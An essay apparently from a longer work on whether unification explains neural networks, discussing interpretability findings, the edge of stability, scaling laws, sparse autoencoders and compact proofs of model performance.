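Language models also show evidence of more general structure. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) look for unity at the levels of concepts, facts about the world, and principles. At the level of concepts, researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of internal activity in the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet that corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge. The pattern occurs when the model receives the bridge's name, an indirect description or a photograph, and it occurs in several languages. When the researchers forced this activity to ten times its normal maximum, the model generated text identifying itself as the bridge. One internal state therefore connects many inputs and affects what the model writes.

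At the level of facts, they discuss work by Li and colleagues (2023) on the board game Othello, in which players trap and flip each other's discs. Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves, without showing it the board or the rules. The model could produce legal moves even after an opening left out of its training. Li and colleagues could also work out from its internal activity whether each square was empty, black or white, with an error rate as low as 1.7%. Freeborn also cites this as evidence that networks can find structure in subjects richer than modular addition.

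But the same model uses many local rules to keep track of the board. For example, one rule updates certain squares only when a player moves to A4 and particular neighbouring squares are occupied. Towards the end of a game, the model also seems to rely less on its representation of the board. So the model has a fairly unified representation of the position but produces it piecemeal. Whether we call the model unified depends on which step we want to explain, how it works out the position or how it chooses a legal move from it.

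Beckmann and Queloz conclude that a language model is a "motley mix" of mechanisms, which range from memorised text to general procedures and often run at the same time. They describe a study by Merullo and colleagues (2025) that separated weights used for many inputs from weights used for only a few. Removing the more specialised weights made models worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but mostly preserved their logical reasoning and their ability to answer questions about a passage they were given.

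A model can have a general mechanism and still give the wrong answer. Researchers have found a circuit in language models that handles the logical form of syllogisms, but other mechanisms that respond to how plausible the statements are can override it. A model is more likely to accept "all apples are edible fruits; all edible fruits are fruits; so all apples are fruits" than an equally valid argument that concludes that apples are institutions.

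Beckmann and Queloz think this gives us less reason to trust such models. A general principle usually works for new cases, whereas a collection of shortcuts may fail on them. If a model contains both, we can't tell from its good results which one produced them. The worry is greater for language than for addition modulo 113, where we can check all 12,769 answers and so don't need to know how the network found them.

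### What users need

In *Beyond Interpretability and Explainability*, Queloz applies the need for unity to what a model tells people. Developers want to know how a model works inside, but he argues that users mainly need its outputs to be systematic, meaning explicit, consistent, comprehensive, connected by reasons, and based on a small number of general principles. He mentions a model that could name Tom Cruise's mother but, when given her name, couldn't say who her son was. Each answer may look fine alone, but someone who understood the relationship could have derived one from the other.

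Queloz thinks that how systematic a model needs to be depends on its use. A model that summarises documents only has to be accurate, and users can check its summary against the original. If people have to decide whether to accept a new claim, they need to see how it fits with other things they have reason to believe. Having only a small number of principles matters most in fields such as fundamental physics, where the aim is to find such principles.

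This is a good reason to want systematic outputs, but the network producing them need not be unified inside. A piecemeal model might give consistent answers because developers check them with a second program, and Queloz himself describes such systems. Conversely, the small network that adds by rotation can't give reasons for its answers. Internal unity could make consistent outputs more likely in untested cases, but we would need separate evidence for that.

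### When a coarser explanation is still faithful

A piecemeal network might still have a unifying explanation if we describe it at a coarser level than its individual nodes. Nikankin and colleagues found thousands of important nodes but only a limited number of types. Many nodes fit the pattern "If the result lies between m and n, raise the scores of the numbers between m and n", with different values of m and n. With a few more patterns and the rule that scores add up, we can explain many of the model's answers. This explanation is reasonably faithful, because we can also use it to predict which answers will get worse when certain nodes are switched off.

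"The model adds the two numbers" is shorter and covers most of the same answers. It is an acceptable summary of what the model usually does, but it would be an unfaithful account of how the model does it. It gives no reason to expect that switching off one group of nodes would harm some sums more than others, and it can't explain the model's mistakes.

A network can use several mechanisms at once without being piecemeal. Beckmann and Queloz describe how Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59. One mechanism estimates that the answer is around 92, while others work out that it ends in 5. Together these are enough to give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5. The same method works for any pair of numbers if the estimate is off by less than 5. The five speeds in the small network also belong to one method.

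Coarse descriptions also leave out exceptions. Nikankin and colleagues assigned a node to a type if the problems that activated it met a 60% threshold for overlap with the problems the type covers, so some nodes don't respond to all of those problems. When the model got a sum wrong, it still had relevant nodes, but on average they added slightly less to the right answer's score. The types are better at explaining why the model is usually right than why it makes a particular mistake. Nikankin and colleagues also chose types that people can recognise, and they acknowledge that the model's own divisions might be different.

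Dividing a network into parts may be a mistake. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) argues that these models mostly represent things through the whole network, and that we can't break this down into stable local representations. The division seems justified in both arithmetic cases, because removing particular parts had the effects that researchers expected, but this doesn't show that we could divide the mammogram classifier in the same way.

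Suppose we found that the classifier relies on the tissue in most images but on a mark left by the scanner in images from one hospital. The explanation "It labels an image 'dense' when the tissue looks dense" would cover almost every label with a single pattern. But it would be false of that hospital's images, where a radiologist most needs to know what the label is based on. A faithful explanation would need two patterns, and we should prefer it even though it is less unified.

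## Whether a few principles explain how networks learn

The small network that adds by rotation and the language models that add by rules of thumb have little in common inside, but gradient descent produced them all. A few principles might explain how networks learn even if trained networks share no single structure. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers have begun to find such principles. They expect a theory, which they call learning mechanics, that covers networks' training process, internal representations, final weights and performance.

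### Learning mechanics

The name comes from an analogy with physics. The gradient of the loss moves a network's weights through the space of possible settings, much as forces move objects through physical space. Physicists had to infer their equations of motion from observation, but developers write the equations for a network and can record every weight at every step. Simon and colleagues conclude that the obstacle to a theory is complexity, since nothing about the process is hidden.

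They offer five lines of evidence. The first is that theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. One example is the deep linear network, which has several layers but no non-linear functions between them. The smallest has two weights, u and v, and turns an input x into u × v × x. Suppose the right answer is always r × x. If each training step is very small, u grows at a rate proportional to v × (r − uv), and v at a rate proportional to u × (r − uv). While both weights are tiny, they grow exponentially at a rate proportional to r, the strength of the pattern, so the initial growth rate is four times as high for a pattern of strength 4 as for one of strength 1. In 2014 Saxe and colleagues showed, under simplifying assumptions, that larger networks of this kind also learn the strongest patterns first. Ordinary networks, too, often learn simple functions before complicated ones.

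The second is that networks are simpler to analyse when theorists imagine them as infinitely large, much as physicists derive the ideal gas law by imagining infinitely many molecules. Depending on how the theorist scales their weights, infinitely wide networks are either "lazy", meaning their internal representations barely change during training, or "rich", meaning those representations adapt to the data. Finite networks can also be lazy or rich.

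Simon and colleagues also cite simple empirical laws, such as the edge of stability and scaling laws, and progress in understanding the settings that developers choose before training. For example, if developers double both the step size and the batch size (the number of examples used for each step) and take half as many steps, the weights often follow nearly the same path. The last evidence is that different networks can end up alike. For instance, image generators with different designs produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

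These results don't yet form one theory. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the solvable non-linear models each capture only part of the dynamics and that nobody has found a framework that unites them. By Friedman's standard, there are still several bodies of results, most with their own assumptions, and no smaller set of principles entails them all.

Simon and colleagues answer several objections. One is that decades of failure show there is no theory to find. They reply that large, successful networks are recent and have given researchers many new regularities to measure. They agree that large language models are too complicated to explain from first principles soon, but think theories of the building blocks are already useful. Others say we need a theory of data instead, but Simon and colleagues think we need both. They also doubt that AI systems will work out the theory without human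 help, and add that people who oversee AI will need a theory they can follow. These are good reasons to continue the research, but they don't show that a few principles will be enough.

Another objection is that a theory of training may never explain a model's high-level behaviour, which is what matters. Simon and colleagues partly accept this. They compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. They expect learning mechanics to describe averages and other coarse statistics rather than everything about a network, because a theory that detailed would be useless. They don't expect it to explain by itself what a network's internal states mean, and they expect it to fail for many small or specially constructed networks.

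### The edge of stability

One of the empirical laws is precise enough to state as an argument pattern. It concerns the step size s, the number by which the gradient-descent rule multiplies the slope.

The one-weight network from earlier learns to turn the input 2 into 6. The slope of its loss is 8w − 24, so the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, is 8. Each step multiplies the distance from the best weight, 3, by 1 − 8s. With s at 0.1, as before, this factor is 0.2 and the weight approaches 3. With s at 0.3, the factor is −1.4, so the weight jumps from 1 to 5.8, then to −0.92, moving further from 3 with each step.

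If the loss is quadratic with curvature c, each step of gradient descent with step size s multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − sc. Gradient descent diverges when this factor is below −1, which happens when c exceeds 2/s. If s is 0.01, the limit is 200. At a curvature of 190, the factor is −0.9 and the distance shrinks. At 210, the factor is −1.1, and after fifty steps the distance is about 117 times as large.

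A real network has many weights, and its loss curves by different amounts in different directions. Its sharpness is the curvature in the most curved direction (the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives). According to the quadratic calculation, training should fail if the sharpness exceeds 2/s.

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* that training usually takes a network to this limit and keeps it there. In one experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers on 5,000 small photographs, using all of them for every step, with s at 0.01. The sharpness rose to 200. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, and the swings grew until, about 215 steps later, the loss jumped. But the loss then went on falling, though unevenly, while the sharpness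 stayed at or just above 200.

Wu, Ma and E (2018), in *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning*, had already measured the sharpness of networks at the end of training. They used 1,000 images at a time, either photographs of aeroplanes and cars or pictures of clothing, and averaged five runs for each step size:

| Step size | Limit (2/s) | Sharpness, photographs | Sharpness, clothing |
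|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 200 | 198.9 | 53.5 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 39.8 | 39.3 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 19.8 | 19.6 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 2 | training failed | 1.9 |

Most of the values are close to the limit, but the clothing network trained with the smallest steps reached only about a quarter of it. Wu and colleagues expected the match to fail for very small steps, because few solutions are that sharp. Cohen and colleagues found that with small enough steps a network can finish training without reaching the limit. Steps that small are often impractical. The sharpness of one standard image classifier would have risen from 6.3 to 2,227.6, so training would have required a step size below 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps, compared with 329 steps at a step size of 0.16.

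We can write the explanation in Kitcher's form:

1. Developers train the network by gradient descent on the whole dataset, with step size s.
2. While the sharpness is below 2/s, training tends to raise it, and nothing else stops it before it gets there.
3. Above 2/s, the weights swing along the sharpest direction by growing amounts.
4. Large swings move the weights towards regions of lower sharpness.
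5. The sharpness therefore settles near 2/s.

Line 3 comes from the quadratic calculation, line 5 follows from the others, and the rest are premises. The blanks are for the network, the data and the step size.

The pattern does well on two of Kitcher's three standards, economy and stringency. It is a single pattern, and the developers' choice of step size fixes the predicted value without any constants fitted to the results. On the third standard, range, it covers many networks but yields only one kind of conclusion about each. Cohen and colleagues confirmed it for eleven network designs on the photographs, and for a small transformer trained on text. It also extends to gradient descent with momentum, a variant in which each step carries over part of the previous one. In the standard version, the limit becomes (2 + 2β)/s, where β is the share carried over, so it is 380 when β is 0.9 and s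 is 0.01.

The explanation's premises also need explaining. Cohen and colleagues didn't know why training raises the sharpness, and Simon and colleagues report that theorists have proved this rise only for deep linear networks. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) finds that the sharpness rises only under certain conditions on its initial value and the step size. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) note that on several other well-understood problems gradient descent often stops further below its limit, so the rise can't be explained by saying that gradient descent always ends up near that limit.

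Theorists understand line 4 better. Suppose a swing of size x adds ½cx² to the loss, and c depends on the other weights. The larger x is, the more strongly gradient descent pushes the other weights toward values that lower c. Damian and colleagues developed this idea into a quantitative theory in 2022. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) goes further and predicts the smoothed path of the weights themselves. The calculation is feasible only for small networks, however, and it loses accuracy when the steps are very large. Kitcher would count this work as an explanatory extension.

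The asymmetry problem arises here too, because we can infer a step size of 0.01 from a sharpness of 200. An experiment by Cohen and colleagues shows that the step size explains the sharpness. They trained a network with a step size of 2/200 until its sharpness reached the limit of 200, then cut the step size to 2/300. The sharpness immediately began to climb again and stopped only at the new limit of 300. So an intervention on the step size changes the sharpness, as Woodward's test requires, but we could not have learned this from the equation alone.

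The pattern is less precise for the networks that people use most. Developers usually train on small random batches, and Cohen and colleagues found that the sharpness then doesn't always settle at a fixed value, let alone one that they could calculate from the settings. Cai, Huang and colleagues therefore proposed a broader definition of the edge of stability in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026). They pause training and replace the loss with its local quadratic approximation. They correct for directions in which the loss curves downwards, because training on the approximation would diverge there at any step size, and then simulate further training with various step sizes. If the simulation starts to diverge at about the step size in use, the network is at the edge.

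Cai and colleagues tested more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 training runs, on language models with up to 787 million weights. Many were at the edge, but models trained on small batches stayed below it, and others left it when the step size fell far enough. With a very large step size, the estimated limit was about a tenth of the step size in use, so training was far beyond the edge, and the models ended with a higher loss. The broader definition covers more networks but is less strict. With the original rule, we can calculate the sharpness from the step size alone, but with the broader definition we have to measure the network to find its limit.

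### Laws with constants to fill in

Scaling laws relate a model's loss to its size and the amount of training data. A common form, due to Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of weights, D is the amount of data, and E is a floor that the loss can't go below. Researchers estimate the five constants E, A, B, α and β from models they have already trained. If α is 0.3, for example, making the model ten times larger halves the second term, because 10^0.3 is about 2.

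The formula applies widely. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) fits it to models that analyse recordings of the heart. But according to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), the constants are specific to a family of models and a task, and the laws aren't necessarily universal. Researchers who have trained fifty models in one family can summarise the fifty losses with five constants and predict the loss of the next model. For another family, they keep the formula but have to estimate the constants again.

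A formula with five adjustable constants can fit many falling curves, and researchers don't always agree on the formula. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) refits data from Hoffmann and colleagues' study with separate terms for a model's width, number of layers and data, which takes seven constants. The choice of formula affects the exponents. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that leaving out the floor changes the exponent for six language models by nearly a factor of two. For example, suppose the floor is 1, and the rest of the loss falls from 1 to 0.5 when the model becomes ten times larger. The exponent is 0.30, but someone who assumes there is no floor sees the total loss fall from 2 to 1.5 and calculates 0.12.

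Although a scaling law's constants have to be refitted for each family of models, the law can still be tested within a family, where a new model could easily contradict it. It is little help in predicting how a new family will behave. The edge of stability in its original form is stricter, since it has no constants to estimate. Scaling laws are better explanations than a barometer reading, because making a model larger lowers its loss, while changing the reading doesn't change the weather. But they don't explain why the loss falls at that rate.

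Kepler's law relating the planets' periods to their distances from the Sun had a similar limitation, because its constant is different for Jupiter's moons. Scaling laws are more limited, because their exponents vary as well as their coefficients. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes that the exponents may vary less than researchers think. It hypothesizes that scaling laws fall into classes, and that within each class the exponents are fixed and changes to a model's design or data alter only the coefficients. The exponents would then be part of the pattern, as they are in Kepler's law. The proposal rests on three earlier papers, and nobody has fully verified it.

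The universality hypothesis conflicts with the mainstream explanation, which traces the exponents to the data. Suppose a model learns more common patterns first, and the kth most common pattern occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/k². After the model has learned n patterns, the total frequency of the rest is roughly proportional to 1/n, so learning twice as many halves the remaining loss. If the frequencies are instead proportional to 1/k^1.5, the remainder falls only as 1/√n. The exponent therefore depends on the data, whereas the universality hypothesis implies that it doesn't within a class. Simon and colleagues say that no theory can yet reliably predict the exponents in realistic settings. A theory that did so would let us derive constants we now have to measure, as Newton did with Kepler's.

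### Whether networks converge

Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that different networks converge on similar internal representations. They found that the better a language model performed, the more its representations resembled those of vision models. They called the representation that networks converge on "Platonic". If they are right, what researchers learn about one network's representations may carry over to others.

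Researchers can compare two networks by checking which items each one represents as similar. Comparing them number by number doesn't work, because each network uses its own internal coordinates. One method takes captioned photographs, finds each photograph's nearest neighbours in the vision model and its caption's nearest neighbours in the language model, and counts how many items the two lists share. Another compares the two networks' similarities for all pairs of items.

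These methods can give different results. Suppose both networks group animals together, vehicles together and plants together, but the animals are close to the plants and far from the vehicles in one network, and the reverse in the other. A cat's nearest neighbours are other animals in both networks, so the first method shows complete agreement, but the second shows a large difference. Simon and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Gröger and colleagues that the apparent convergence depends crucially on the measure, and they leave open which measure is appropriate and how widely the convergence holds.

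Even if networks reliably converge on similar representations, researchers would have to explain that convergence before using it to explain anything else. In 2025 Ziyin and Chuang proved that deep linear networks converge because of an effect of training on random batches. Simon and colleagues cite other recent evidence that points to structure shared by different kinds of data. On either account, learning about one network's representations tells us something about another's, so both unify the observations by Myrvold's measure. To decide between them, researchers need to vary the data and the training method separately.

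### Sharing a design

Many networks also resemble each other for the simpler reason that their developers chose the same design. Researchers first built transformers for translation, then used them for images, speech and protein structures, and some welcomed this as a unification of machine learning. Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022), in *Should attention be all we need?*, argue that the usual reasons for valuing unity in natural science transfer poorly to this case.

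In natural science, a unified theory often describes something that its subjects already share. Falling stones and planets, for example, both have mass, whether or not anyone has noticed. Some researchers hope to find a similar connection between artificial networks and brains, but Fishman and Hancox-Li find little support for it. In 1998, a neuroscientist proposed six minimum conditions for a biologically inspired network. Artificial networks met two of them at the time and have moved little closer to meeting the rest. Developers adopted transformers because they worked, and part of that success came from improvements that also help older designs. If every developer used transformers, there would be fewer designs to explain, but nobody would understand transformers any better.

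Fishman and Hancox-Li also discuss Friedman's example of the kinetic theory, from which the gas laws follow. Nobody can similarly derive a transformer's success at translation and at labelling images from a description of its design. Fishman and Hancox-Li borrow a distinction between a network that is "one model", whose mechanisms each serve many tasks, and one that is "many models", made of separate mechanisms joined together. Knowing how the second kind translates may not help us understand how it labels images. The language models that researchers have examined seem to fall between the two.

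Simplicity doesn't clearly favour a shared design either, because a general model that replaces several specialised ones is usually more complicated. Fishman and Hancox-Li add that scientists often value simple theories as more likely to be true, but that it isn't clear what it would mean for a transformer to be true. I think this is their most important point. Newton's theory makes claims about planets, whereas a trained network is one of the things a theory of learning has to explain.

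One of their reasons for doubt, that theorists couldn't describe the built-in preferences of even simple networks, has weakened since 2022. Simon and colleagues cite later studies that accurately predict features of image generators by assuming a preference for local structure. But this supports the distinction between a design and an explanation, because the assumed preference, rather than the design, explains the features. The edge of stability also supports the distinction. It appears in networks with many different designs, so a shared design can't explain it.

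### From averages to outputs and weights

The laws discussed so far concern a whole network or its average performance. Suppose a scaling law correctly predicted that the mammogram classifier would agree with experts on 77% of its 8,977 test images. We could infer that they disagree on about 2,065 images, but not which ones. We can infer even less about a particular image from sharpness, since networks with the same sharpness can give it different labels. This resembles Kitcher's view of the electron beam, where physics explains the chance of an event but not the event itself. But the classifier's labels aren't random, so a more detailed theory could explain them.

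Theorists already have one for lazy networks. They can calculate a quantity, K, that measures how much a small training step on one example would change the output for another. In the one-weight network, K is the product of the two inputs. Suppose the weight starts at 0 and we train the network to turn 2 into 6. Its output for 5 will then be 6 × K(5, 2)/K(2, 2) = 6 × 10/4 = 15. This is correct, because the trained weight is 3, but we didn't need to know the weight. With more examples, the calculation combines all the training answers in a similar way. It explains a single output from the network's design, starting point and training data. But it assumes that internal representations hardly change, and realistic networks usually learn by changing them.

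Prasetya asked for a smaller set of principles that entails the weights. In one sense we always have one, because the weights follow from the learning rule, the network's design, the starting weights and the data. For the network that adds modulo 113, this derivation could be short. A program can generate the sums from a rule and the starting weights from a single random seed, so a few thousand characters might determine every weight, which is a much shorter description than a list of the weights. Yet someone could run the program and still not know that the network adds by rotation. A short derivation isn't enough if the only way to follow it is to repeat the training.

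The two-weight linear network allows a better kind of derivation. When the training steps are very small, u² and v² change by the same amount, so u² − v² stays constant. Suppose the weights start at 1.75 and 0.25, and training makes their product 2. The difference of their squares is 3 at the start, so it must be 3 at the end, and the only positive numbers that satisfy both conditions are 2 and 1. We have derived both final weights from two principles without following the steps in between.

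The constant exists because of a symmetry. If we double u and halve v, the output stays the same. Simon and colleagues describe similar constants in non-linear networks, though these are only approximately constant when training uses random batches. For a classifier with eleven million weights, such constants would leave most of the weights undetermined. To meet Prasetya's demand, we would have to derive much of the rest from general laws and a summary of the data, without refitting the laws to each network. We wouldn't need to derive every weight, since some differences between weights don't affect the outputs. But for the addition network, for example, we would have to derive before training that rotations will appear, and how the starting weights select the five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues could identify those frequencies only by examining a network that had already learned to add.

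## Using unification to judge explanations of AI systems

Nobody can yet derive a large network's weights from general laws, but people already have to choose between explanations of particular networks. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) offer a framework for doing so in mechanistic interpretability. They first require an explanation to be valid, then compare valid explanations by their virtues, including unification.

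Ayonrinde and Jaburi set four conditions for a valid explanation. It must explain the network itself, rather than something outside it such as the procedure that picks words from a language model's scores. It must also refer to things that exist inside the network, trace a step-by-step causal chain to the behaviour, and make predictions that could turn out false. A decision tree fitted to the mammogram classifier's labels is invalid, however neatly it accounts for them, because it does not refer to things inside the network. A complete list of the classifier's multiplications and additions meets all four conditions, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider it a poor explanation because it is no simpler than the network.

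The framework therefore puts causes first and unity second, as Strevens does. The virtues it uses to judge explanations come from Wojtowicz and DeDeo's analysis of probability, Thomas Kuhn's list of what scientists look for in a theory, the physicist David Deutsch's demand that explanations be hard to vary, and Hempel's emphasis on laws. Ayonrinde and Jaburi include unification among these virtues, but they consider simplicity, success with new data and being hard to vary the most important for choosing between explanations.

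They define the unification of an explanation E as

Unif(E) = the expected value of log [ P(x | E) / ∏ P(xᵢ | E) ],

where x is the whole body of possible data and the xᵢ are its separate items. This is Wojtowicz and DeDeo's co-explanation score, averaged over the data that E leads us to expect instead of calculated for the data we have.

The formula works badly for networks, because most explanations of a network are meant to determine its outputs, and any explanation that does so scores zero. "It adds the two numbers modulo 113" scores the same as a list of all 12,769 answers. We could follow Myrvold and leave part of the explanation blank, such as the number 113, but we would have to decide which part.

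### Four methods, all rated poorly

Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate four methods. Clustering sorts a network's inputs or internal activity into groups and uses the network's behaviour on a typical member of each group as a guide to the rest. This gives no causal chain, so clustering fails a validity condition regardless of its virtues. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that redescribe another network's internal activity as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Circuit analysis looks for the parts of a network that carry out a task, and tests the choice by switching parts off. Compact proofs evaluate explanations from other methods by using those explanations to prove how accurate a network is.

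Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate all four methods poorly on unification, using their own judgement under a rubric rather than calculating the ratings from the formula. The rubric gives a poor rating to a method that "places no weight on a unified account rather than a disjunction of accounts". Circuit analysis is a clear case. Researchers usually study one task at a time, and they don't favour an explanation for citing parts that also serve another task. Yet there is evidence that language models reuse some parts across tasks, such as the "induction heads" that help them continue a repeated sequence.

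Ayonrinde has worked on sparse autoencoders and Jaburi on compact proofs, two of the methods they rate, so their low marks for unification are at least not self-serving. But the rubric concerns what a method rewards, and a method that ignores unity may still produce a unified explanation, as one did when Nanda and colleagues found that a small network adds by rotation.

### Choosing features by description length

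Researchers have usually preferred sparse autoencoders that use as few features as possible at a time. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, argue that researchers should minimise description length instead. If L features are active, each needs B bits for its strength and log₂ D bits to pick it out from a dictionary of D features, so the description takes about L × (B + log₂ D) bits.

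Ayonrinde and colleagues apply this to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, which represents each token (a word or part of a word) by 768 numbers at each layer. Listing those numbers at 7 bits each takes 5,376 bits. An existing autoencoder uses about 65 features from a dictionary of 25,000, which takes 65 × (7 + 14.61) ≈ 1,405 bits. At the other extreme, the dictionary could contain a separate feature for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that only one is active at a time. They calculate that this takes 13,993 bits, but they seem to have multiplied 7 by 1,999 where their formula adds them. The sum is about 2,006 bits.

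The ordinary autoencoder still gives the shortest description, though by a smaller margin, but the comparison is tilted in its favour because it reproduces only 93% of the variation in GPT-2's activity, while the alternatives lose nothing. The figures also leave out the length of the dictionary. At 7 bits a number, 25,000 features of 768 numbers each take about 134 million bits, and the savings over the plain list exceed that after roughly 34,000 tokens. A dictionary with an entry for every possible text would never save as many bits as it takes up, which is a better reason to reject it than the figure of 13,993.

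Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the standard on handwritten digits. They trained autoencoders of different sizes that reproduced the images equally well. Those with the fewest active features learned features that looked like whole digits from the dataset, while those with many active features used small fragments. The shortest descriptions came from features that resembled pen strokes, which could be reused in several digits. The researchers had not specified strokes in advance, so this is some evidence that description length favours the kind of reusable part that a unificationist wants.

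Minimizing description length also limits feature splitting, in which an autoencoder learns dozens of features for, say, the letter P in different contexts. Suppose that 10% of passages are in French and 10% are legal. The autoencoder could have one feature for each property, or three features, for French only, legal only and both. With three, a French legal passage activates one feature instead of two, so a researcher who prefers fewer active features will always choose three. Under description length, the choice depends on how often the properties coincide. If they are independent, recording which features are active takes about 0.94 bits per passage with two features and 0.95 with three, so two are slightly better. If 9% of passages are both French and legal, two features still take 0.94 bits but three take only 0.60, so it is better to have a separate feature for the combination.

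Ayonrinde and colleagues don't think compression alone makes something interpretable. They also require that people can understand each feature without knowing which others are active. The autoencoder describes the network's activity, which isn't the same as explaining its behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite evidence that some features have little effect on what the network does. A short description can therefore include features that the network hardly uses.

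### How short a guarantee an explanation supports

Compact proofs connect the explanation to behaviour more directly. We can always find a network's accuracy by trying every possible input, but if we understand how the network works, we should be able to guarantee its accuracy with less calculation. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63, a task with 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs.

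The networks solve the task by attending more to larger numbers and copying whatever they attend to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Gross and colleagues used these facts to write programs that calculate a minimum accuracy for a given network. One program checks only inputs with at most three different numbers, because a mathematical property of these networks extends the result to all other inputs. A shorter program also groups all the numbers well below the largest, and replaces some of the network's calculations with simpler approximations.

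| Method | Operations, roughly | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group small numbers and approximate | 2 million | 70.2% |

The program must return a valid minimum for any network and any explanation it receives, so a false explanation produces a low guarantee rather than a false one. The shorter proofs used more of what Gross and colleagues knew about the networks. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantees were higher when the approximations fitted the network better.

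This is close to Kitcher's idea of unification, since one piece of reasoning replaces millions of separate checks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's low rating of the method makes sense if it measures whether the method connects several tasks or networks, because each proof concerns one network doing one task, though within that task the method strictly rewards unity.

Judging an explanation by the guarantee it helps prove may not work for large networks. Where the explanation leaves something out, the proof has to allow for the worst case. When Gross and colleagues approximated several parts of the attention calculation separately, the worst-case errors compounded until the guarantee was useless, although the actual errors were small. A poor guarantee can therefore mean that the explanation is wrong, or only that nobody can show that its small errors cancel out.

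### Two accounts of the same networks

A dispute about small networks that learn to combine rearrangements shows what the method can settle. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, and doing one rearrangement after another has the same effect as a single one of the 120. Mathematicians call such a system a group, and addition modulo 113 is another example. The network receives two rearrangements and has to output the one that results from combining them.

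Chughtai and colleagues claimed in 2023 that these networks represent each rearrangement as a matrix, a square table of numbers, and multiply the matrices. Stander and colleagues studied the same task in 2024 and described the networks as working by elimination. Each node is associated with a set of rearrangements, such as the 24 that move the first object to the third place. If the right answer is in the set, the node's two inputs cancel and the node stays inactive. Otherwise the node becomes active and raises the scores of answers outside the set relative to those inside it.

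In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) concluded that both teams had correctly described individual nodes but hadn't fully explained how the nodes work together. Chughtai and colleagues didn't explain how the network's nodes multiply matrices. Stander and colleagues described when a node's inputs cancel, but many choices of weights would make them cancel in those cases, including some that would make the network perform badly.

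Wu and colleagues found a more specific structure. With four objects, we can picture it as a tetrahedron whose corners stand for the objects, and rearranging the objects moves the corners onto one another. With five objects, the network can use five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four-dimensional space. Each node handles a pair of these points, possibly the same point twice, and the full calculation needs a node for each of the 5 × 5 = 25 pairs. Both earlier observations about nodes follow from this structure. Wu and colleagues also proved that if a node's response to one of its inputs fits both observations, it must have this form.

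Their account also explains why the networks learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another whose matrices are the same size, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The common one needs at least five points and the rare one at least ten, so a complete calculation takes at least 25 nodes for the first and 100 for the second. This is a real gain in unification, because nobody could have predicted which representation would be more common by just joining the two earlier accounts with "and".

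Wu and colleagues then trained 100 networks on the five-object task and tried to turn the explanations into guarantees:

| Basis of the guarantee | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying all 14,400 pairs | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Stander and colleagues' account | 0% | not reported |
| Wu and colleagues' account | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The guarantee averaged 50.4%, but about half the networks got one near 100% and most of the others got zero. When Wu and colleagues looked inside the networks, they found that 45 didn't fit their account, for example because some of the pairs of points were missing. The other 55 had an average guarantee of 91.7%.

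So the new account is more unified within a network but covers fewer networks. All 100 networks fitted both of the earlier observations, but only about half fitted the structure that was supposed to unify those observations. Anyone who wants to understand a particular network has to check which kind it is, because the unified account is false of many networks that give the same answers.

The 0% result is weaker evidence against Stander and colleagues' account than it may appear. Wu and colleagues had to translate the informal account into a program, and they acknowledge that the program may have assumed the worst more often than necessary. They regard a high guarantee as strong evidence for an explanation, but a low one as only weak evidence against it.

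Wu and colleagues' strongest criticism concerns the experiments Stander and colleagues ran to support their account, in which they altered parts of a network and observed the effects. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiments on a network for which the account could not be true, and the results again appeared to support it. An intervention is weak evidence for an explanation if the network would probably have responded the same way had the explanation been false.

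### Explanations that AI systems write

AI systems also write explanations in ordinary language, and researchers can look for unity in that text. Valentino and Freitas (2022), in *Scientific Explanation and Natural Language*, examined collections of written explanations that researchers use to build and test systems for answering science questions. They found that some general sentences recur across many explanations, although nobody designed the collections to show this. Definitions and statements about what kind of thing an object is connect these general sentences to particular cases. For example, an explanation of why a nail gets hot might combine the statement that a nail is a metal object with the general fact that metals conduct heat.

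They conclude that the main function of an explanation is to unify, but that it must also cite causes or mechanisms, as most explanations in the collections did. This is closer to Salmon's later view than to Kitcher's, since they don't treat unity as a substitute for causes.

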